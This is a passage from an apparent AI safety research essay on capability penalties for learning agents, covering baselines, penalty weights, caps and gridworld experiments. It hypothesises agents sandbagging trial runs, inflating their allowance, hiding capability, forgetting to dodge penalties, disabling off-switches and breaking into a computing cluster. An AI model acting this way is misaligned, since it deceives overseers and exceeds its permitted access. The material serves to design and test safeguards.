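Their baseline policy did nothing, so they didn't test a reference that learns, but their experiments suggest that running a reference in parallel can remove a bad incentive. In the sushi gridworld, adding the reference reduced the agent's interference from once per episode to zero when the researchers computed the values exactly, and from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05 when they estimated the values with a neural network.

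### When the reference learns late

A reference may learn the right things but at the wrong time. If the reference reads the textbook at step 4 and the agent reads it at step 2, the agent is 15 units ahead for two steps. Its penalty is 30 units if a level penalty applies to the gap at every step, or 15 if a one-off penalty applies once. The agent can avoid the penalty by waiting until step 4 and still collect its reward at step 5, so waiting is better for it at any positive penalty weight.

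The owner loses nothing from that delay. But suppose reading at step 2 would let the agent finish two steps sooner, and each step saved added 5 to the reward. The agent would still wait if the weight were above a third with the level charge, or above two-thirds with the one-off charge, because it would be penalized for being faster than the reference.

Designers can avoid this by making the whole allowance available from the start. They run the reference to the end of the task and record the largest lead it ever has over an idle agent in each subject $k$. They then add that lead to the inaction baseline at every step:

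$$B_t^k = C^k\big(s_t^{(0)}\big) + \max_j\Big[C^k\big(s_j^{\text{ref}}\big) - C^k\big(s_j^{(0)}\big)\Big]$$

The agent can now learn its 15 units of materials science at any step without a penalty. Scoring the subjects separately matters because otherwise the agent could skip the textbook and use the allowance for half of the general course.

### What "anyway" can mean

The example assumes that designers have a suitable reference. In practice they have to choose one, and people who talk about what an agent "would have learned anyway" may have different comparisons in mind.

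They may mean the plan that does the task with the smallest gain in capability. Turner's answer to the question about the textbook pointed this way, since he expected the agent to prefer plans without unnecessary gains. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected task reward under plan $\pi$, let $q$ be the standard that the designers ask for, and let $G(\pi)$ be the capability that the plan gains. The reference is then

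$$\pi^{\text{ref}} = \arg\min_{\pi} G(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \geq q$$

If $q$ is 100, the agent following this plan reads the textbook and gains 15 units, so the course is surplus. If $q$ is 110, the agent can't be sure of reaching the standard without the course, so all 45 units become required even though $q$ is only a tenth higher. The designers should therefore set the standard before they see how well the agent does.

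They also have to define $G$ with care. If they add up the plan's capability over all ten steps, the plan with the lowest total cuts off the feed at step 1, reads the textbook as late as possible at step 4, and erases it after step 5. With a level charge, an agent that reads the book at step 2, keeps it and leaves the feed alone would be penalized 160 units against this reference, compared with 135 against the inaction baseline. The reference plan itself would involve stalling, forgetting and interfering. To prevent that, $G$ should count each gain that the plan makes through its own actions once, and give no credit for losses.

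The table gives the level charge against several references, all of which leave the feed open.

| What the agent does | Reference reads at step 2 | Reference reads at step 4 | Reference reads at step 4, erases after step 5 | Reference reads at step 2 and takes the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at step 4 and keeps it | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Reads at step 2 and keeps it | 0 | 30 | 105 | 0 |
| Reads at step 2, erases after step 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
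| Reads at step 2 and takes the course | 240 | 270 | 345 | 0 |

"Anyway" can also refer to what an ordinary or weaker agent would have learned on the same task. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so a penalty measured against doing nothing doesn't stop the agent from spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but add that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Turner wanted to replace inaction with a simpler policy, which is another default of this kind. In the discussion of a post by Krakovna, he called this policy "dumber" and described the agent's job as improving on it.

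This simpler policy starts afresh from the agent's current state at each step, so it allows for an agent that is slow. If the agent hasn't read the textbook by step 3, the simpler policy would read it then, so the agent can do the same without penalty. An agent that reads it earlier than the simpler policy would have is still penalized.

A weaker agent isn't always a modest learner. If designers train it only on the task reward, it will take the general course, because 120 is more than 100. The course then costs the real agent nothing, as the last column of the table shows. A weaker agent may also need more study. Suppose the reference starts with 10 units instead of 20 and has to read a 10-unit introduction before the textbook. If the designers compare levels of capability, the real agent is 10 units ahead before it has done anything, and pays for that. They can compare gains instead:

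$$B_t = C_0 + \big(C_t^{\text{ref}} - C_0^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Economists call this subtraction difference in differences and use it when two groups start from different positions. It removes the penalty for the agent's head start, but it also lets the agent gain 25 units without penalty when the task requires only 15. A reference with the same starting knowledge as the agent avoids both problems.

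Finally, the comparison may be with what the designers expected the agent to do. Rohin Shah defended a version of this in an online exchange with Krakovna about what makes people feel that someone has affected them, using other drivers as his example. Compared with drivers who suddenly do nothing, as if they had fallen unconscious at the wheel, everyone who keeps driving has an enormous effect on everyone else. Compared with drivers who never left their garages, every driver on the road has an effect, because an empty road would be faster. People expect others to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no effect compared with that expectation.

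Krakovna objected that this needs a lot of information from people that is subjective and hard to obtain. A person may not even have one definite expectation. Krakovna said that when someone's behaviour surprises her, part of her often thinks she should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that he knew no clear way to turn the idea into code. He had offered it as an account of people's reactions rather than as a design for a penalty.

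Expectation is also ambiguous as a baseline, because "expect" can mean predict or require. Designers who have watched many agents take unnecessary courses will predict that this one will too. If that prediction sets the baseline, the agent isn't penalized for a habit they wanted to discourage. They need a baseline set by what they require, in the way a manager expects staff to arrive on time. Regulators face a similar choice when they estimate the effects of a new rule, because firms don't always obey existing ones. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2010), common practice is to assume full compliance with existing requirements and to test separately what happens if compliance is lower. For the solar cell agent, this means comparing it with an agent that keeps to its job, even if few agents do.

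### Finding out which learning the task requires

Whichever meaning designers choose, they need to tell required learning from surplus learning. A direct way is to run several copies of the agent in a test environment without the textbook, and several others without the general course. If the first group never produces a working cell and the second group does, the textbook is required and the course isn't.

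Withholding one source at a time can mislead designers when sources overlap. If two textbooks cover the same material, the copies succeed when either one is withheld, so neither book looks necessary. Designers would have to withhold both to learn that the task needs one of them. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten sources have 1,024 combinations.

Another method is to use a penalty to identify the required learning. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it when they used neural networks instead of computing values exactly. Designers of a capability penalty could raise the weight in the same way during trial runs with the stepwise baseline, and treat whatever the agent still learns at the highest workable weight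 as required. In the basic solar cell example, that weight is just under 6.7, and the agent then reads only the textbook, which is the right answer.

The method fails with the 150 experiments because the agent takes the course at every weight at which it does the work. The designers can fix this by changing the reward for the trial runs. If they give a reward of 1,000 for a cell that meets the standard and nothing extra for a better one, taking the course doesn't increase the agent's reward, so the agent skips it at any positive weight. The designers then arrive by trial at the same least-learning plan as before.

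Hindsight can distort all of these methods. Suppose the agent has two books, each equally likely to be the one it needs, and reading either would add 15 units. Half the time it reads the wrong one first. Someone who already knows the answer can judge that the wrong book wasn't required, and the agent will then be penalized for 15 units of honest search in half of all runs. Invention involves a lot of such search. The reference should therefore start with the same information as the agent and have to search too, so that the unsuccessful searches a competent researcher would make also count as required.

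### Running a control

Economists who evaluate rules and programmes also have to estimate what would have happened anyway. EPA defines a baseline as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation", and points out that the economy would change even without the regulation.

Without such a comparison, a training programme for unemployed people can look more effective than it is. If 100 unemployed people take a welding course and 60 have jobs a year later, a before-and-after comparison would credit the course with all 60. But many of them would have found a job without it. If 45 people in a similar group of 100 found jobs without the course, it accounts for only 15 of the 60.

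The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. By step 10, an agent that reads the textbook and takes the general course has gained 55 units since deployment. The reference has gained 25 over the same period, 10 from the feed and 15 from the textbook, so only 30 of the agent's 55 units are surplus.

Finding a similar comparison group for a training programme is difficult because people who volunteer may be keener to work than people who don't, so evaluators prefer to assign places by lottery when they can. Designers can copy an agent exactly, but a copy with the same reward and materials will do just what the agent does, leaving no excess learning to penalise. The control should have the agent's starting knowledge, task, data, tools and time, and differ only in a limit on surplus learning, such as a restricted library or a reward that stops increasing at the required standard.

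Designers must also decide when to make the copy. The EPA advises economists to start their comparison before a rule takes effect if firms have already changed their behaviour in anticipation. If the solar cell agent hears on Monday that its task begins on Friday and takes the general course in between, a copy made on Friday will have taken it too. The copy should be made before the agent learns about the task.

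Results will vary between runs, because a learning agent may come across a useful article early or late. Suppose 16 runs of the reference gain 15 units on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The average is uncertain by about 1 unit, but a new run will typically differ from it by about $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.1$. If the results are roughly normally distributed, and designers want to penalize a well-behaved agent by mistake in only one run out of 20, they need a margin of about 1.65 × 4.1, or 7 units. The agent can then learn 7 units more than the average reference without penalty.

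More reference runs barely reduce this margin, since most of it comes from chance in the agent's own run. Giving the reference the same feed and the same chance events as the agent helps more. Designers can also add up the excess over several tasks before penalizing it, so that a task on which the agent learned less than the reference offsets one on which it learned more. With ten independent tasks and 16 reference runs for each, a margin of only about 2 units per task keeps the risk of error the same.

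There may be more than one reasonable reference. The EPA accepts that economists sometimes need several baselines, but tells them to use as few as possible and not to combine results from different ones. The same warning applies to scoring subjects separately. Suppose one way to design the cell needs 15 units of chemistry and another needs 12 units of physics. If the penalty's designers took the higher allowance in each subject, the agent would be allowed 27 units, more than either plan needs. They should compare the agent with each plan as a whole and penalize it for the smaller excess.

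Repeated runs are expensive, so designers may want to predict the reference's learning from its record on earlier tasks. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how little can be inferred from such a record. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. They then construct two models of the world that agree on everything observers have seen so far but recommend different treatments for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Observers can't tell from the record which model the AI uses, so they can't predict its choice for these patients.

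Their general result is less bleak. Past behaviour only partly determines what an AI will do in a new environment, even if the AI always picks what it believes to be the best option and has correct beliefs about its old environment. But observers can sometimes rule out at least one decision, and this is most likely when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. For a second solar cell made from similar materials, the reference's record may be a good guide. For a first battery, designers should run the control again or allow a wide range.

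### Inflating the allowance

Once the baseline includes required learning, the agent gains if the task seems to require more learning. At a weight of 1 with the one-off charge, the agent skips the general course and earns 100. If it can persuade the designers that no one could design the cell without the course, it takes the course without penalty and earns 120. It might argue this directly, choose a method that needs the course when a simpler one would work, or deliberately fail the trial runs in which designers withhold the course.

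An agent could also teach the control by writing up the whole course in notes the control can read, and then both would know the material. The control therefore needs its own isolated memory. It also needs a reward that doesn't depend on the size of the allowance, or it will have the same reason as the agent to learn too much.

Carbon credits can create a similar incentive when a forest project earns them for the difference between forecast and actual deforestation. The owner can then earn more by raising the forecast than by protecting more trees. If the forecast is 1,000 hectares and the loss is 400, the project earns credits for 600. But if the forest would have lost only 500 hectares without the project, the project has saved 100, and the other 500 hectares of credits come from the forecast being too high.

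The comparison with carbon credits fits best when the task happens only once. Nobody can observe the same forest in the same years without the project, so the forecast is hard to check, and the people who know the forest best may be the ones who profit from a high forecast. When designers can repeat a task in a test environment, they can run the control themselves instead of relying on the agent's account of what it had to learn. A company that wants a more capable agent also has its own reasons to accept a generous allowance, just as a buyer who wants cheap credits may not ask many questions about the forecast.

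Even an honestly set allowance gives the agent no reason to leave any of it unused. If the margin for error is 7 units, and reading a short booklet would use 5 of them and raise the task reward by a tenth of a point, the agent will read the booklet. A small penalty on all learning, including required learning, would discourage this.

### When the agent's record sets the next allowance

When an agent is given many similar tasks, basing each allowance on what it learned last time carries a danger that economists know from planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise that does better today earns more now but faces a harder target later. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, recalls that when a Soviet factory met or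 exceeded its plan, planners raised its target for subsequent years, so the manager had less reason to make an effort.

With a capability penalty, the direction of the effect depends on what designers take from the record. Let $A_n$ be the allowance for task $n$ and $x_n$ the amount the agent learns on it. Suppose that after each task the designers move the allowance a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards what the agent learned:

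$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \eta\,(x_n - A_n)$$

An extra unit of learning above the allowance costs the agent $\beta$ now, but it also raises every later allowance. If the agent goes on exceeding its allowance, and discounts each task by a factor $\delta$ relative to the one before, the net cost of the extra unit is

$$\beta \cdot \frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta+\delta\eta}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.5$, this is only 18% of $\beta$. If the designers adopt the last amount as the next allowance ($\eta = 1$), it is 10%. A ratchet weakens any incentive that depends on the target, so the factory manager produced less because his incentive was to produce, while the agent learns more because its incentive is not to learn.

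If designers set the agent's allowance at the least learning with which it has ever succeeded, the agent will avoid saving on learning, just as the factory manager held back output. Suppose the agent notices that it could design the cell for one order after reading half of the textbook, which would add 8 units instead of 15. Doing so would permanently lower its allowance to 8, and it would be penalized for 7 units whenever a later order needed the whole book. It therefore reads the whole book every time and never shows that half was enough for that order.

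Experiments with people suggest the basic effect is real. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) modelled firms that respond to higher output by raising output requirements or cutting pay, and tested the model in an experiment. They observed substantial ratchet effects without labour market competition, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. The result without competition is more relevant to a deployed agent, because it can't leave for another employer.

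Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) studied whether the ratchet effect also weakens the incentives of executives and other senior managers. They used a dynamic model to show that the tests in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists, and they proposed a better test. The size of the effect in any one company is not a reliable forecast for a designer's agent.

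*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the fact that a firm generally knows more than the central planner about what it can produce. An agent may likewise know better than its designers how little it needs to learn. But designers can test a copy of the agent with half the materials, which a planner can't do with a factory. The test works only if the copy doesn't hide what it can do. On the other hand, an agent that calculates its total reward over many tasks may exploit a ratchet more consistently than a person would.

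The simplest protection is to leave the agent's own record out of the allowance. Designers can use a fixed reference and commit to keeping it for a stated number of tasks. Commitment is one of the remedies Bhaskar examines. When designers replace the reference, they can base the new one on fresh runs of a separate control, which also keeps surplus learning from one task out of the baseline for the next.

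### Bringing back task-specific judgement

The main objection to the reference-learner baseline is that it requires the kind of judgement these penalties were meant to avoid. Under Krakovna's post, a reader asked whether a baseline should take account of whether the default outcome is good or bad. Krakovna answered that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, which impact penalties generally try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

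In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues explicitly rule out using an effective strategy for the task as the baseline policy. They want the baseline only to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. The reference-learner baseline instead excuses learning that the agent did cause, such as the solar cell agent's learning of materials science, because the designers approve of the reason for it.

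The best reply is that designers have to make this judgement whichever baseline they use. Any penalty that lets the agent read the textbook but stops it from taking the course has to distinguish between the two. Under the stepwise baseline, the weight makes that distinction, and designers have to know roughly how much learning the task needs in order to set it. The reference makes the same judgement visible, so other people can check it. The judgement is also narrower than listing everything the agent must not do. Designers have to state the standard for the task and choose a library, a time limit and a control, and they can use much the same set-up for many tasks. Some of the information may come from existing records, such as what human engineers read before they designed earlier cells.

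This reply only partly answers the objection. A general penalty is supposed to protect against harms that designers haven't thought of, but a reference is only as good as their idea of the task. If they wrongly include the general course in the reference, the penalty won't discourage the agent from taking it, however large the weight. If they wrongly leave out the textbook, the agent is penalized for reading it but will still read it if the weight is moderate. These mistakes are not equally serious, so a designer who is more worried about surplus capability than about lost work should leave doubtful items out.

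The reply is weakest for tasks that no existing agent can do. Designers often deploy a new agent because older ones failed. If the reference agent reads the textbook and then fails to invent anything, the 15 units it learned are at best a lower estimate of the learning needed to succeed. Designers can still exempt the learning that they know the task requires and apply a one-off penalty to the rest. If the invention needed another 40 units, a weight of 0.7 would reduce the agent's reward from 100 to 72, and it would still do the work.

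## Setting the weight so that required learning is still worthwhile

Designers who can't specify a good reference can penalize the agent for everything it learns, including what the task requires, and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues treat breaking eggs to make an omelette this way. The agent is penalized for breaking the eggs but still breaks them, because the reward for the omelette is larger.

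Unlike a free allowance, this gives the agent a reason to choose a 10-unit handbook over the 15-unit textbook if either would do. An exemption also removes protection. Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting an AI's output message from a low-impact rule, but warn that the message can still be very dangerous. Similarly, a penalty that exempts materials science does not limit how much materials science the agent knows.

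### The range of weights that works

The weight $\beta$ has to be low enough that the textbook is worth reading and high enough that the general course is not worth taking. If $r$ is the reward that a piece of learning adds and $g$ is the number of units the agent pays for, the condition is

$$\frac{r_{\text{surplus}}}{g_{\text{surplus}}} < \beta < \frac{r_{\text{required}}}{g_{\text{required}}}$$

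With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for 15 units to earn 100 and would be penalized for another 30 to earn an extra 20. The weight therefore has to lie between 20/30 and 100/15. The table also gives the limits for the other baselines, assuming the agent never erases anything.

| Baseline and charge | Agent skips the course above | Agent reads the textbook below |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, one-off charge | 0.67 | 6.67 |
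| Inaction, level charge, 10 steps | 0.083 | 0.74 |
| Inaction, level charge, 100 steps | 0.0068 | 0.067 |
| Reference learner, one-off charge | 0.67 | no limit |

The stepwise range leaves a fairly wide margin for error. If the designers choose a weight of about 2.1, they could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and still get the behaviour they want.

The inaction baseline is much more sensitive to the length of the run. Over 100 steps, reading the textbook incurs a penalty of 1,485 units, so the agent reads it only if the weight is below 0.067. Every weight that worked in the ten-step run is higher than that. A designer who tunes the weight on short trial runs and then deploys the agent for longer will unintentionally prevent it from doing the task. In this example, that happens in any run longer than 81 steps.

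One fix is to penalize the agent's average excess over the run instead of the total. The range of suitable weights is then 0.83 to 7.4 for a ten-step run and 0.68 to 6.7 for a 100-step run, so a weight of 2 works for both. However, the agent must not be able to prolong its own run, or it could reduce the penalty by idling.

The range for the weight also changes if the agent can delete what it knows after collecting its reward at step 5. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty is then 60 units for the textbook and 90 for the course, and the range becomes 0.22 to 1.67. A designer who assumed that the agent would keep everything might have chosen a weight of 0.1, and the agent would take the course and then delete what it learned.

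Krakovna and colleagues chose their weights by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 on each gridworld and keeping the one that performed best. On the solar cell task, two of these values (1 and 3) would work with the stepwise baseline, two (0.1 and 0.3) would work with the inaction baseline over ten steps, and none would work with the inaction baseline over 100 steps. They measured performance with a score that reflected what the designers wanted and that the agent never saw, but designers who had such a score for a real task would hardly need the penalty.

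### When no weight works

A single weight can't always make the required learning worthwhile while discouraging surplus learning. Suppose the owner pays 20 for a simple cell, and designing it requires a textbook that adds 40 units of capability. A panel also rates how well the agent presents its design, and a persuasion course that adds 10 units would raise the ratings enough to earn another 30. No weight works here, because the required skill adds more capability than the surplus one and earns less. The design payment alone justifies reading the textbook only if the weight is below 0.5, but the agent skips the persuasion course only if the weight is above 3.

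At weights between 0.5 and 1, the penalty for reading the textbook alone would exceed the reward. The agent reads it anyway, because the two together bring a reward of 50 and a smaller penalty. Above 1, it does nothing. The designers therefore can't get the agent to do only what they asked by adjusting the weight, because it does either everything or nothing.

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with the same problem. Its controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether the waste is toxic or harmless. With a high weight, the plant stands idle. With a lower one, the controller may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic. Changing the weight can't fix this, because the measure treats all waste alike. A capability score that counts persuasion and materials science in the same units has the same flaw.

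Changing the reward often helps more than changing the weight. Armstrong and Levinstein want the task reward to be capped at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that the agent can't earn enough extra reward to outweigh a large penalty. If the original solar cell reward were capped at 100, the course would add no reward and any positive weight below 6.67 would work. In the persuasion example, the owner could stop rewarding ratings.

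### Starting with a heavy penalty and relaxing it

Designers usually don't know the rewards and gains well enough to calculate the range. Turner proposes starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then relaxing it slowly until the agent does something useful. He worked out that for this to be safe, catastrophic plans must incur a much larger penalty than reasonable ones, so that a reasonable plan becomes the agent's best option well before a catastrophic one does.

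Suppose the solar cell agent could also break into a university's computing cluster, which would add a total of 150 units and earn a reward of 160. With the stepwise baseline, the agent's best plan changes as the weight falls.

| Weight | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Above 6.67 | Nothing |
| 0.67 to 6.67 | Reads the textbook |
| 0.38 to 0.67 | Reads the textbook and takes the course |
| Below 0.38 | Breaks into the cluster |

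The designers wouldn't need to know this table. It would be enough to know that any dangerous plan adds at least ten times as much capability as the textbook, and that no plan earns more than 160. A dangerous plan then can't beat doing nothing until the weight is below 160/150, or 1.07, while the textbook becomes worthwhile at 6.67. The ratio between the two weights is at least

$$\frac{g_{\text{dangerous}}}{g_{\text{useful}}} \cdot \frac{r_{\text{useful}}}{r_{\text{max}}} = 10 \times \frac{100}{160} = 6.25$$

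In Turner's example, catastrophic plans have at least ten times the impact of reasonable ones, utility runs from 0 to 1, and the reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3, which together guarantee a ratio of three.

Because the guarantee concerns a ratio, designers should divide the weight at each trial instead of subtracting from it. Lindner and colleagues object that a search with a fixed step may always jump from a weight that causes inaction to one that causes unsafe behaviour. Starting at 14 and subtracting 7 each time would do that here, because the weight would go from 7 to no penalty. Halving the weight can't skip a range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end.

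Turner suggests basing the starting weight on something trivial, such as the impact of making one paperclip. For a learning agent, this could be the gain from reading one page. If a page adds 0.05 units, a weight of 2,000 makes the penalty for reading it equal to the entire reward of 100. After nine halvings, the weight is 3.9, and the agent reads the textbook and then stops.

Required learning can break Turner's condition, because his reasonable plans have a small impact and a plan that needs a great deal of study does not. If the cell required more than about 94 units of learning, the break-in would become worthwhile at a higher weight than the honest plan, so the agent would go straight from doing nothing to breaking in as the weight fell. With the textbook and 150 experiments, the honest plan adds 165 units. The break-in then earns more and incurs a smaller penalty, so the agent prefers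 it at every weight low enough for it to act. If a designer relaxed the penalty step by step, as Turner recommends, the first plan the agent carried out would be the break-in.

The reference-learner baseline restores the condition because the honest plan then incurs no penalty, so the designers don't have to relax it to get the work done. They can also penalize access more heavily than skills. If the 150 units from the break-in are all access, a weight of 5 on access rules out the break-in, while a weight of 0.5 on skills still lets the agent run the experiments. The agent would also take the general course, but that is a much smaller failure than the break-in.

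Armstrong and Levinstein described the same procedure in 2017 and doubted that it was safe. They wrote that designers might lower the weight a million times without effect, then skip the whole safe range on the next step. Turner's condition answers this objection only where designers have good reason to believe the condition holds. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't. When the task requires learning, a successful trial shows that the agent designed a cell, but the designers still have to find out what else it learned on the way.

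### Scaling the penalty

A weight of 2 means nothing until someone fixes the units. If the designers change their tests so that every score doubles, they have to halve the weight, and if the owner doubles every reward, they have to double it. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem with the test units by dividing the penalty by the agent's ability when it does nothing. The equivalent for a capability penalty is to divide each gain by the baseline:

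$$\beta \cdot \frac{\max(C_t - B_t,\ 0)}{B_t}$$

With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 15/22, or 0.68, for the textbook and 30/38, or 0.79, for the course. The usable range for the weight is about 25 to 147.

Turner's complaint about his own early formula applies here too, because the denominator grows as the agent learns, so later gains are penalized less. Suppose the designers choose a weight of 100, which works well on the first task. Once the agent has more than 150 units, the penalty for a course that adds 30 falls below 20, and the agent starts taking courses it would have skipped. In small steps, the total penalty for going from $C_0$ to $C$ is roughly $\beta \ln(C/C_0)$, so going from 1,000 units to 2,000 is penalized no more than going from 20 to 40. Splitting a gain into small steps also reduces the total penalty. Reading the textbook one unit at a time would bring a penalty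 of 0.53 instead of 0.68.

Designers can keep the benefit of scaling by dividing the penalty by a fixed number, such as the agent's capability at deployment. Turner and colleagues also mention dividing by the penalty for some mild action. If the mild action is reading a short article, and designers measure its effect once at the start, the weight becomes the penalty for one article's worth of learning. People can then sensibly debate whether that penalty is too high.

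Scaling also explains why, in the 2019 gridworld experiments, the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal when the weight $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so it lost all of the ability that the formula divides by. The scaled penalty was therefore $\lambda$, and the reward minus the penalty was $1-\lambda$, whichever auxiliary goals the researchers had drawn.

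A capability penalty that counts only increases wouldn't penalize the agent for ending a run. But it has a similar threshold. If a task requires the agent to double its capability in one step, the penalty after scaling is exactly $\beta$, so with a reward of 1, the agent won't do the task if the weight $\beta$ is above 1.

### A weighted penalty or a hard cap

Designers can limit how much the agent learns instead of penalizing learning. In the original example, capping the gain from the agent's own actions at anywhere from 15 to just under 45 units lets it read the textbook but not add the course. The same cap works for ten steps or 100, whatever the size of the reward.

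Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits over fixed penalties whenever a requirement is not negotiable. They point out that a weight sets a rate of exchange between objectives, and the level that results is a by-product. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusted the weight during training reached it with 15 of 20 settings. It also classified 84% of cases correctly, against 74% for the closest fixed weight. The task was small and unrelated to capability, and they concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. But in another experiment, a fixed penalty needed seven training runs to reach a target that an adjustable one can reach in one.

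Their argument about accountability seems at least as important here. If a safety team approves an agent for up to 40 units of new capability, anyone can check whether it has stayed within that limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a weight from 0.7 to 0.6 can look like routine tuning, even though it lets the agent take the general course.

A cap can also produce behaviour that no fixed weight can. In the persuasion example, a cap of 40 units lets the agent read the textbook but not take the course. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can represent an implied limit, because at the right weight the penalized and capped problems have the same solution. Ramirez and colleagues show that this holds for convex problems, where returns diminish smoothly, but can fail for others. Required learning is often not convex, since reading half a textbook may earn no reward.

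Even an adjustable weight may not work well for such a task. The simplest method raises the weight after a run in which the agent exceeded the cap and lowers it after a run in which the agent stayed below the cap. In the persuasion example, the weight would hover around 1 while the agent alternated between doing everything and doing nothing. Ramirez and colleagues found similar instability in a different problem and fixed it by damping the adjustments.

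A simpler solution is to penalize only learning that exceeds the cap. The textbook then incurs no penalty, the persuasion course is penalized for 10 units, and any weight above 3 gives the right behaviour. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. The reference-learner baseline is one such penalty, and its cap is the amount the reference learns. If the agent keeps its knowledge in files, designers can also enforce a cap directly by refusing to save any file that would raise the agent's test score above it.

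The case for a penalty over a cap is strongest when designers don't know how much learning the task needs. Suppose it might be 15 units or 50. A cap of 15 would stop the work if the task needed 50, which is the omelette problem again, because no reward could justify exceeding the cap. A cap of 50 would leave room for the general course if the task needed only 15. A stepwise penalty with a weight of 1 handles both cases. With a reward of 100, the agent still comes out ahead after learning 50 units, and taking the course still lowers its score. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit quantities with no clear threshold.

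Turner also prefers a weighted penalty to a cap because it tends to leave a wider margin before a catastrophic plan becomes the best one. In the computing cluster example, a cap that starts at 15 units has to rise tenfold before it allows the break-in, while the weight has to fall from 6.67 to 0.38, a factor of more than 17. Designers can also use both. With a weight of 1 and a cap of 100 units, the agent can learn what a difficult cell requires and is penalized for each unit, and the cap rules out the break-in even if someone later raises the reward for it.

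## Testing the penalty for forgetting, stalling and hidden capability

The forgetting, waiting and blocking described so far are predictions about an agent that maximizes penalized reward. Researchers have tested similar predictions for side effects, first in small gridworlds and later in larger environments. Learning a skill was not part of the task in any of the gridworlds, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning.

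### The gridworld experiments

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines with several measures of deviation. They trained a simple learning agent on each combination for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored the agent 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the behaviour the designers feared, but did not show it the score.

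In the sushi restaurant, the agent earned 50 for reaching a goal square, and removing the dish from the belt did not change the length of the trip. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized for changes in reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt and scored 0. With the other two baselines, they left it there and scored close to 1.

In the vase world, the agent earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, it then put the vase back and scored 0. Without discounting, a penalty on losses alone didn't cause this, because the agent could still reverse the move and had no penalty to offset. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well.

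An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour in both. The agent needed a penalty to behave well only in a third world, where the shortest route pushed a box into a corner.

One pass in the sushi world was misleading. A measure based on how hard it is to return to the starting state caused no interference, but only because the agent could never return there. The penalty was always at its maximum, so nothing the agent did could change it. A capability penalty could pass in the same way if its measure barely changed when the agent learned.

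Turner and colleagues named their five worlds after what could go wrong with the crate (Options), the person (Damage), the off-switch (Correction), the rescued vase (Offset) and the pallet (Interference). Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead. Their penalty used 30 random auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67.

| Agent | Worlds in which it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
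| Starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction baseline | Offset |
| Stepwise baseline, penalty on losses only | Correction |
| Stepwise baseline, learning agent without rollouts | Correction |
| Stepwise baseline, planner with rollouts | None |

The version that penalized only losses failed Correction because escaping shutdown is a gain. A capability penalty penalizes gains, so it should do better on Correction, but neither paper tested a penalty on gains alone.

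Every agent that Krakovna and colleagues trained with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' planner, using the same baseline, disabled a similar switch. The penalty weights may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight weights for each world, whereas Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and noted that their agent would have left the switch alone at any weight above 1.

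### SafeLife and later tests

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns, and it can easily wreck fragile green patterns that have no effect on its reward. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random.

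Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels without spawners, a penalty weight of 1 gave a reasonable compromise between reward and safety, though the agents still did a lot of damage. At larger weights, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks. On levels with spawners, the penalty grew soon after the start whatever the agent did, and an agent with the opportunity would rather destroy the spawners than let them produce new cells. Destroying the spawners is the closest large-scale parallel to cutting off a data feed. They called the choice of a baseline for training "very much an unsolved problem".

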